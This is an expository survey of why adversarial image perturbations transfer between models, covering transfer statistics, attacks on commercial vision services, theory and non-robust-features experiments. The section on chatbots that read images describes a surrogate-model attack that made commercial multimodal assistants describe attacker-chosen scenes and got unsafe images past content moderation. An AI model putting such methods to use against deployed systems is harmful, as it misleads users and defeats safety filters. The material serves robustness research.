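Liu and colleagues compared how five networks labeled images in a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. The boundary of the correctly labeled region was in nearly the same place for all five. Far from the original image, the networks gave different wrong labels, even the three from the ResNet family. Each network produced at most 21 of the 1,000 labels in the plane, so no step within it could reach most classes. One photograph is not enough to establish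 a general pattern, but the transfer rates are consistent with this one. When targeted examples were computed on one network, another gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time.

Attacking several networks together tends to find points that all of them assign to the chosen class. In a second plane, the four source networks' regions for that class overlapped. ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, had a smaller region for that class in the same area. Targeted examples computed on four networks made the fifth give the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time.

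The digit attacks show that an untargeted attacker has little control over which wrong label the model assigns. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, MetaMind's model classified 89% of the perturbed 3s as 8s. As the budget grew, the model classified most digits as 4s or 8s.

Newer attacks have not closed the gap between untargeted and targeted success rates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) computes examples on one ResNet-50, with perturbations limited to 16 out of 255, and tests them on eight other models. On average, the untargeted attack succeeds 79.9% of the time and the targeted attack 8.5%. Some targeted attacks do succeed on commercial services. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), Google Cloud Vision labels a perturbed hamster and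 a perturbed arctic fox as corn.

### How image services fared in later tests

Measuring an attack's success is harder on a commercial service than on a laboratory model, because the service chooses its own labels and returns several at once. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Amazon's service labelled a picture of a baseball "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in descending order of confidence. A rule based only on the top label would count this as an error.

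Mao and colleagues therefore listed acceptable labels for each of ten ImageNet classes and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, and as matched if the service returned a label for the same wrong class the source model had predicted. The table shows averages over many combinations of ResNet source model, training method and attack.

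| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

A service may return the right and wrong labels together, so an image can count as matched without being misclassified. Alibaba's second figure can therefore exceed its first.

These rates are far below those from the attacks on digit classifiers, partly because they are averages over strong and weak attacks. The fast gradient sign method caused misclassification about 12 percentage points more often than the targeted minimum-distortion attacks did.

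Mao and colleagues present the matching rates as evidence against Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted examples from a single network almost never transfer with their labels. The comparison is weak because Mao and colleagues treated whatever wrong label the source model gave as the target label, even when the attack had not aimed for it. Their source models also had only ten classes, and it is harder for an attacker to get one specific label out of 1,000.

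More recent attacks work better. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* reports tests on the image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei with the same budget of 16 out of 255. Average accuracy fell from 60.28% on unaltered images to 15.55% under its own attack, a loss of about three quarters, and to 31.05% under a 2018 method. The perturbations did not cause all the errors, since accuracy on unaltered images was as low as 47% on Tencent. Because the attacks and counting rules differ between studies, it is impossible to tell whether the services themselves have become more vulnerable since 2022.

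Small samples are another problem. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compares attacks on Baidu's service using 60 images. Its loose rule counts an attack as successful if the top label is wrong, and its strict rule requires the correct label to be missing from the top five. It reports a lead of at least 5% over earlier methods, which could be as few as three images.

Laboratory tests of face recognition may overstate transfer because they skip the face alignment that real systems perform. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, studied perturbations that people can add to their own photographs to stop recognition systems from identifying them. Most of the published evaluations they examined shrink the whole photograph, or a box around the face, before giving it to the model. Deployed systems usually locate the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and scale the face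 to a standard position, and crop it.

When Parlayıcı and colleagues added these steps without changing the perturbed photographs, the success rate of a standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of their own earlier attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. The loss came mainly from resampling the pixels, which weakens a pattern designed for a different grid. An attacker can allow for this by including the alignment step when computing the gradient. This raised the success rate by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and three recognition models that the attack had not used as sources.

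### Chatbots that read images

Targeted transfer has improved most against multimodal models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language. In the 2025 tests, untargeted examples computed on three ImageNet networks reduced the average accuracy of five such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from 79.2% to 47.5%. The researchers gave the models the correct label and asked whether the image showed it.

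Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tried to make ten commercial models describe a scene chosen by the attacker instead of the one in the image. Their source models were three versions of CLIP, a public network trained to match images with captions. The attack changes an image so that CLIP represents it like the chosen scene and its caption. Earlier attacks compared only the final layer's output. This one also uses several late layers, randomly switches off parts of the networks during the search, and penalises perturbations that work much better on one source model than on another.

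The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods that used the same source models. It reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, without querying any of them while computing the attack. Nie and colleagues also got unsafe images past content moderation, and found that making the models reason for longer was not a reliable defence. These rates are not directly comparable with Clarifai's 18% or the 8.5% between ImageNet models, because the attacker wanted a description that fitted the chosen scene, and many answers would fit.

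### Estimating the risk

Researchers carried out all these attacks as tests. Papernot and colleagues attacked their own models, and the wrong answers from Clarifai and the other services went to the researchers who had sent the images. The tests show what an attacker could do, but not how often criminals use transferred examples or how much damage results.

A company can still try to estimate how likely such an attack is to succeed against its model, but it doesn't know which source model an attacker will use and cannot test them all. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes testing with at least three source models, some similar to the company's model and some not. The similar ones should share more of its weaknesses, but testing only with them may miss weaknesses that the others would reveal.

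They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same images. In its linear form, the score is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two networks' internal activations, with one row for each image and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is near 1 if the same pairs of images have similar activations in both networks, and near 0 if the networks' patterns of similarity are unrelated.

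Cox and Bunzel suggest choosing at least one source model scoring about 0.55 or more and at least one scoring about 0.35 or less. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so these thresholds select models near the two ends of the usual range. The company would then attack its model from each source and use regression to turn the results into a risk estimate. Cox and Bunzel do not specify the regression or test the procedure, so it is not yet clear how well results from a few source models can predict the success of an attack from a different one.

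*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* reports that, across 60 detectors and 3,540 source–target pairs, a low attack success rate from one source model, or a low average over many, could hide weaknesses that other sources exposed. A company that reports only the average over its chosen source models could therefore underestimate the risk from an attacker who picks a better one. Keeping the model and its training data secret does not remove that risk, since even the strictest tests found weaknesses that attackers could exploit using quite different detectors.

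## Theory and geometry of shared errors

A tiny change to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and the same change can cause the same mistake in a second network trained on different digit images. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for both effects, based on the arithmetic of weighted sums.

### Many small changes add up

With d inputs and weights w₁ to w_d, a linear classifier's score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, so one step of the fast gradient sign method can raise the score by:

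w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · m · d

Here m is the average absolute weight. If m is 0.1 and each input changes by ε = 0.01 in every case, the score changes by 0.01 with 10 inputs, by about 0.8 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and by about 150 with the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because their designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. On MNIST, they found that a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum for each digit, misclassified 99.9% of fast-gradient examples when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. The error rate was 89.4% for a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

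A radial basis function (RBF) network is confident only when an input lies close to a stored pattern. In one study, an RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the examples made to fool it, but with low confidence. The researchers also tried to build deeper networks with similar resistance, but these could not fit the training data well.

The formula implies that larger inputs are much more vulnerable only if the average weight stays the same as the input grows, but the weights can shrink. If someone enlarges an image by repeating each pixel in a 2 by 2 block, a classifier can divide its weights by four and give the same answers as before. The attacker then needs exactly the same change per pixel. A larger input makes the attack easier only if the model learns to rely on the finer detail.

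Trained models seem to be easier to fool when their input images have more pixels. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained separate models at each size. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool a model on 90% of images. For one network, which compressed its input as a JPEG before classifying vegetable seeds, this change fell from 0.0000294 at the smallest size to 0.0000066 at the largest.

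Taking square roots shows that the change per pixel fell from about 0.0054 to 0.0026 on a scale of 0 to 1, a factor of two, while the input grew 39-fold. A linear score with a constant average weight and a constant gap to the boundary would have needed a change 39 times smaller. The effect is in the direction expected from the linear argument, but much smaller.

Other researchers have tried to prove that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable for any classifier. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. In a high-dimensional cube, most points in any region that fills less than half the volume lie close to the region's edge, so a small change moves them out of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially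 as the resolution rises. For classes this concentrated, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the vulnerability they measured comes mainly from the geometry and the data or from the design of neural networks.

Even a valid proof of inevitability would not explain transfer. Two classifiers could both have errors close to every image, but in different directions.

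### Similar weights from different samples

A perturbation transfers between two linear classifiers only if their weights point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they do because learning algorithms generalise, so a linear classifier trained on one subset of the data ends up with roughly the same weights as one trained on another. They suggest that neural networks all resemble this linear classifier and so share its errors. The weights don't have to match exactly, because any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough step along it can cause an error.

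To test the idea, they computed adversarial examples on the deep maxout network and gave those that fooled it to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Counting only the examples that each model misclassified, these rates rise to 84.6% and 54.3%. Dividing the first rate for each model by the second shows that the examples fooled the softmax classifier about 65% of the time and the RBF network about 29% of the time, which explains much of the difference between 54.6% and 16.0%.

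The RBF network is a better baseline than chance. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but models tend to output a few wrong labels more often than the rest, as MetaMind's classifier did with 8s. The softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 30 percentage points more often than the RBF network did. This suggests that the maxout network's errors have a large linear component, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity doesn't account for all of them.

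They also trained twelve maxout networks and averaged their outputs. If each network's errors were unique to it, averaging should have removed most of them. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples designed to fool all twelve networks together and 87.9% of those designed to fool only one.

These tests compare different kinds of model and different random seeds, but not different training samples. The twelve networks differed in their starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. Goodfellow's lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives more direct evidence. It shows the weights of two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s, and the two sets of weights look much alike.

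### A worked example with two samples

How similar the weights should be depends on the size of the samples. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose two classes have means μ and −μ, and each sample equals its class mean plus noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. A simple classifier reverses the sign of the samples from the second class and averages all n samples to get an estimate w of μ. It classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x.

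Classifiers A and B learn in this way from separate samples. Their weights are μ + e_A and μ + e_B, where the two errors are independent and each has a squared length of about σ²d/n. In many dimensions, the errors are nearly perpendicular to μ and to each other. The dot product of the two sets of weights is therefore about ‖μ‖², and each set has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. The expected cosine of the angle between them is approximately:

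cos ≈ 1 / (1 + σ²d / (n‖μ‖²))

An attacker who knows only classifier A moves an input along A's weights. A step of length s moves it s × cos closer to B's boundary. If the input starts equally far from both boundaries, the perturbation must be 1/cos times as long to cross B's boundary as to cross A's. The table uses d = 784 and sets σ and the length of μ to 1.

| Samples per classifier | Cosine between the weights | Length needed to cross B's boundary, relative to A's | Accuracy on new samples |
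|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 8.8 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 83% |
| 30,000 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 84% |

The last column shows why a defender can't easily avoid this result. Accuracy and similarity rise together because both depend on how closely the weights follow μ. With 100 samples, the classifiers share little but are not much better than guessing. With 30,000, they come close to the best accuracy possible here (84%), and a perturbation that crosses one boundary needs to be only 3% longer to cross the other. Even at 100 samples, A's weights are closer in direction to B's than a random vector would be, which would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

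The logistic regression models in the five-subset experiment fit this account. Each learned from 10,000 digits, and almost all of the adversarial examples transferred between them. The neural networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on halves of MNIST fit it less well. Each saw 30,000 digits, yet most of the adversarial examples failed to transfer between networks with the same layer sizes, even when stretched. The values of σ and μ are arbitrary, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but noise in a linear rule seems too small to explain so much failure. The nonlinear parts of the networks probably differed too.

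*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about linear models in a more general setting. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. The paper proves that, for linear models trained with a common family of losses, how well an attack transfers depends directly on how similar the models are.

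### A direction shared by all linear classifiers

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves a result that holds however the classifiers were trained, whereas the worked example assumes one particular way of learning. Given a set of training points with labels y = +1 or −1, one direction lowers every point's score for its correct label, under every linear classifier that labels all the points correctly.

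That direction comes from the support vector machine with the widest margin. A standard result gives its weights as w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Now take any other classifier with weights w and offset b, and let γ be its smallest margin, meaning the smallest value of y(w·x + b) over the training points. Then:

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

Adding b changes nothing because Σ αᵢyᵢ is zero. Since the dot product is positive, moving a point labelled +1 against w*, or a point labelled −1 along w*, also moves it towards the other classifier's boundary.

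For two classifiers trained on independent samples of size n, the proof looks for a large set of points that both classify correctly and then uses the direction for that set. With high probability, the set contains at least this many points from each sample:

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

Here ρ is the share of training points that a classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right, B is the maximum length of its weight vector, and R is the maximum length of an input. If ρ is 5% and BR is 10, the formula guarantees about 21,300 points from each sample of 30,000. For samples of 1,000, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

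The theorem does not limit the size of the perturbation, which may have to be so large that a person would notice it or read the image differently. It also shows that a shared direction exists, but not that an attacker would choose it. An attacker who knows only one classifier will usually move the input straight towards that classifier's boundary, and Charles and colleagues illustrate a case in which this direction never reaches the other's boundary.

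Their experiment tested the directions an attacker would compute. They trained 50 support vector machines and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST images, and attacked them with projected gradient descent. Two random sets of this size share about 1,700 images, so the training sets were not fully separate. Adversarial examples from one support vector machine often fooled others, and examples from one network often fooled other networks. Network examples also worked against support vector machines, though less well. Support vector machine examples fooled networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

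Charles and colleagues had predicted this asymmetry by studying a class of simple two-layer networks. In these networks, the region for one of the two labels is convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For inputs in that region, the vector from a training example of that class to one of the other class is a shared direction. The same vector works on linear classifiers because both of their regions are convex. The support vector machine's direction need not work on the networks, because it can run along a curved boundary without crossing it. The size of the perturbation matters here too, because adding the whole vector turns one training image into another with a different correct label.

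### How many directions transfer

Two models are more likely to share an adversarial direction for an image if each has many of them. If each had only one, transfer would require an unlikely coincidence. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to count the perpendicular directions that fool a model.

A short lemma limits how many mutually perpendicular directions can lie close to g, the gradient of the loss in d dimensions. At most 1/α² of them, rounded down, and never more than d, can each make an angle with g whose cosine is at least α. The limit follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem in which the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. An attacker reaches the limit by choosing directions that all make the same angle with g. With 25 directions, each has a cosine of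 1/5, so a step along one of them raises the loss about a fifth as much as an equal step along the gradient.

If a step of length ε must raise the loss by γ to cause an error, the required cosine between the step and the gradient is α = γ/(ε‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The number of directions is then about (ε‖g‖/γ)², which grows with the square of the budget ε. The paper prints the fraction for α upside down, which would mean that a larger budget gives fewer directions.

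The main tests on MNIST limited perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. Between two fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions per image that fooled the source, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. The most vulnerable images had over 200 directions that fooled the source. Between two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. Random combinations of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time for the fully connected pair, compared with 80% and 63% for the convolutional pair.

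The count of 44 depends on the large budget. If a boundary is flat and lies at distance D from an image, a budget of 5 allows about (5/D)² perpendicular directions. The team measured an average D of 1.64 for a similar fully connected network, which gives only about nine. A few images very close to the boundary can raise the average count much higher, because each has a great many directions, but part of the 44 may also come from a flaw in the method.

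Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a flaw in how Tramèr and colleagues measured dimension. After computing perpendicular directions, Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, which changes the direction of a perturbation. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. The counts of 44.28 and 24.87 are therefore not reliable measurements of dimension, although the perturbations still fooled the networks.

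Paiton and colleagues search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, then repeatedly for the smallest one perpendicular to all those already found, keeping the pixels within range throughout. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found 50 directions for each of 100 test images and then stopped searching. The later directions needed only slightly longer perturbations. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 0.25, the tenth direction still fooled an ordinarily trained network on about 89 of the 100 images.

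On MNIST, by contrast, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the 500 digits tested. Along random combinations of the first six directions, the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values 90% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the dense region of errors that Tramèr and colleagues described on the same dataset.

The new measurements still support one part of the linear explanation. The boundary stays close to the image across many directions, so adversarial examples don't sit in the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. But the boundary is not flat. Paiton and colleagues found that it curves both towards and away from the image at every point they examined. They did not test whether their directions transfer, so we still don't know how many truly perpendicular directions two models share.

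### How far apart the boundaries lie

For an attacker, the number of shared directions may matter less than how much further a perturbation has to go to fool a second model. Tramèr and colleagues moved MNIST digits in a straight line until each model's answer changed, then compared the distances across models. The lines ran towards an adversarial example, the nearest test digit of another class, or a random image that the model classified differently.

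For two undefended neural networks, the source's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the digit in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries averaged 0.32. A perturbation of about 1.96 would therefore reach the target's boundary in a typical case, well within the budget of 5. Adversarial training of the target widens the gap. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also closer to each other than to the digit in the other two directions, so the models seem to divide up the space in similar ways even where no attacker has looked for errors. The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in its adversarial directions.

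The averages don't show how results vary between digits, and the team did not split the training images between the models. Training the models on separate images probably widens the gap, since the stretched examples of Szegedy and colleagues transferred much less often between models trained on different halves of MNIST than between models trained on the same half.

On ImageNet, the evidence for similar weights is much weaker. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five large networks at the same photographs were almost perpendicular, which they take as evidence against the claim that different models share weight directions. Yet the networks' boundaries lay close together in a plane around a photograph of an anemone fish, and along the gradient of one network, all three ResNets switched to the same wrong label, "orange".

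Even when the cosine is small, an attack may transfer if the attacker can use a larger perturbation. By the rule in the worked example, a cosine of 0.05 would require a perturbation 20 times as long. Liu and colleagues' results roughly fit this. Perturbations with a root mean square below 2, on a scale of 0 to 255, were enough to fool the source network but transferred poorly, while those that transferred well had a root mean square of about 23. The rule is only a rough guide for perturbations this large, because the gradient changes along the way. In the same plane, even moving against the gradient, which at first makes the network more confident in the right answer, led to an error sooner than moving in a random direction.

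Errors very close to an image may also be specific to one network. Liu and colleagues found a small hole inside the region where VGG-16 recognised the fish that none of the other networks had. An attack that stops at the nearest error can land in such a hole. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar effect with a method that searches for errors only within the region around an image where a network is exactly linear. The method fooled the source on 93% of digits. Of the perturbations that fooled the source on digits both models had classified correctly, only 17% transferred, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method.

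### Moving towards the other class's average

An attacker may not need a source model. Tramèr and colleagues studied a perturbation that depends only on the data. It moves an input in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other class. To push a 3 toward a 7, for example, it adds a little of the average 7 and removes a little of the average 3.

Shifting an input along the difference between the class averages works against any linear classifier whose weights point at least partly in that direction. If the classifier makes few errors, a step of about half the distance between the averages is typically enough. A theorem extends this to models that first convert the input into features and then apply a linear rule, as neural networks do in their last layer. It requires that the final weights point partly along the difference between the class averages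 of the features, and that shifting the input shifts the features mostly along that same difference. When both conditions hold, the perturbation fools the model on at least some inputs.

The team tested a shift with a Euclidean length of 4 on models that tell 3s from 7s, a task where guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Features shift as the theorem requires |
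|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

A quadratic model also uses products of pairs of pixels. The final weights of all four models pointed partly along the difference between the averages. Every linear or quadratic model the team found without this property had low accuracy. Accurate linear and quadratic models for this task therefore share errors, whatever samples they learned from.

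An error in the proof makes the theorem's condition too easy to meet. The proof sets a limit on how much the part of the feature shift perpendicular to the difference between the averages could help the model. If Δ is the cosine between the final weights and that difference, the proof puts the limit at 1 − Δ, but by Pythagoras's theorem it is √(1 − Δ²). For the linear model, Δ was 0.55, so the limit should be 0.84 instead of 0.45. Correcting this might change some of the "yes" entries to "no", but it doesn't affect the measured accuracies.

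This explanation applies most directly to training sets that don't overlap. Two large samples of 3s have nearly the same average, so an attacker can estimate the shift from digits that the target has never seen. The classifiers in the worked example learned only such an average. The same approach worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps used to train malware detectors. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features per app cut a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65%, and a neural network's to 72%.

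However, the shift is a crude attack. Its length of 4 is more than twice the average distance to the boundary in an adversarial direction, the convolutional network still classified three quarters of the altered digits correctly, and some of those digits contain a faint "ghost" of another digit. The averages can explain some shared errors, but attacks that follow a model's gradient must also find errors that the averages don't explain.

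### Vulnerable models that share no errors

Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing errors, so a model can resist transferred examples even if it doesn't resist direct attacks. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample to show this, starting with a linear and a quadratic model trained to tell 3s from 7s. At first, more than 60% of fast-gradient examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between the two models.

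They then altered two pixels near the centre of every image and allowed pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s. Their product therefore identifies the digit perfectly, but neither pixel is informative alone. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern, a standard example of something a weighted sum cannot detect. The linear model could use only the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model could multiply the two pixels.

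Both models were still easy to fool. Ordinary fast-gradient examples worked on the linear model, and the quadratic model could be fooled by changing the sign of one pixel, which reverses the sign of the product. Neither attack transferred to the other model, so the attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both at once.

The two models had learned from exactly the same images, so sharing training data does not guarantee shared errors. The errors in this example depend on which patterns the models use, and different models can rely on different patterns in the same sample. Similar models trained on separate samples can still rely on the same patterns, including non-robust features, which help predict the label but which a small perturbation can reverse. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) groups this work with two later studies that also attribute failed transfer to a mismatch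 between models, either because they extract different fragile features or because their features are weakly correlated.

The artefact was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has a similar property. Some newer measurements suggest that models trained on natural images can also have different weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the input regions in which classifiers are most sensitive to attack. Similarity was close to zero between ordinarily trained classifiers, and perturbations from plain projected gradient descent transferred weakly. Similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different architectures, and transfer was stronger.

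## Experiments that rebuild the training data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models trained on separate samples can share errors because they learn similar non-robust features. On this view, ordinary photographs contain many of these fragile patterns, which people don't notice, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them. To test this, the team changed the training images and labels and kept the ordinary training procedure.

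### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one.

A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. A useful feature therefore points to the correct class on average, though not for every input.

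A useful feature is robust if, for some γ above zero:

E[min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

S is again the set of permitted perturbations. The feature still predicts the correct class on average when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation in S for each input.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so the attacker can, on average, make it point to the wrong class.

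An example with invented numbers shows why a classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose each input consists of two measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2.

| Measurement | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
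|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The second measurement is the better predictor, and the most accurate classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first. That classifier is right 98.7% of the time on unaltered inputs but about 9% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses the first measurement alone is right 84% of the time on unaltered inputs and 79% under attack. Two classifiers trained on separate samples would both learn to rely on the second measurement, so both would be vulnerable to changes in it.

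Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this model and prove that adversarial training makes the classifier treat measurements like the second one as less certain than they are, so it gives them less weight.

### Images that keep only what a robust model uses

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. The team instead used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that it had learned mostly robust features. For CIFAR-10, they built a "robust dataset" as follows:

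1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.
2. Feed it a training image x and record g(x), the activations in the layer just before the output.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, and adjust its pixels until its activations are close to g(x).
4. Give the adjusted image the label of x, and repeat for every training image.

Step 3 minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where x_r is the image being adjusted. Anything left over from the random starting image should be unrelated to the new label, so only the features that the robust network uses should help predict that label.

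The team then trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they built another dataset using a normally trained network as the filter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
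| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network gained some robustness without training on any adversarial examples, and the control shows that the rebuilding process itself did not cause this. The gain is still far smaller than what adversarial training achieves, partly because the rebuilt images differ from ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on rebuilt test images, compared with about 48% on ordinary ones.

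Later tests used stronger or larger attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues applied AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to a network trained on a robust dataset they had built themselves. Its robust accuracy was 18.93% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Li, Wang and colleagues consider the robustness of such networks largely illusory, but their lowest figures come from max-norm attacks, which Ilyas and colleagues had not designed their dataset to resist.

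Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, also found a large gap under max-norm attacks. With a budget of 3/255, a network trained on a robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy, while an adversarially trained one kept 83.2%. With a budget of 8/255, they kept 2.0% and 61.6%. The larger budget allows a Euclidean change of about 1.7, more than three times the largest in the table above.

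To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robust dataset as a filter for another dataset. The resulting images looked like their random starting images, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. This suggests that the network had again learned fragile features, from images meant to exclude them, possibly because a robust feature, such as the shape of an animal, consists of many small details that a network can still learn through ordinary training. Filtering the data therefore doesn't replace adversarial training.

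### Images relabelled with the wrong class

The other rebuilt data put the fragile features to work on their own. Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-50 and followed these steps:

1. For each training image, choose a target class.
2. Perturb the image with projected gradient descent until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the image's correct label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

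The Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, which is about 2 levels per number on a scale of 0 to 255 if the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image. To a person, the training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels.

The team chose the targets in two ways. In the random-label set, each image's target is random, so its visible content is almost useless for predicting its new label. In the shifted-label set, each class gets the label of the next class on the list, so all birds are labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would classify real birds as cats and get almost every test image wrong.

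| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the target class. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the networks trained on random labels scored 55% and those trained on shifted labels scored 44%, so the patterns are unlikely to be quirks of one test set.

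When the team computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, a new network trained on the shifted-label set reached only 5.8% accuracy on the correct labels. It had learned the visible content and gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

Other groups have reproduced the effect, but its size varies. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Their networks reached 59.24% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). These figures average the accuracy of each class, so a network cannot score well by always choosing the most common one.

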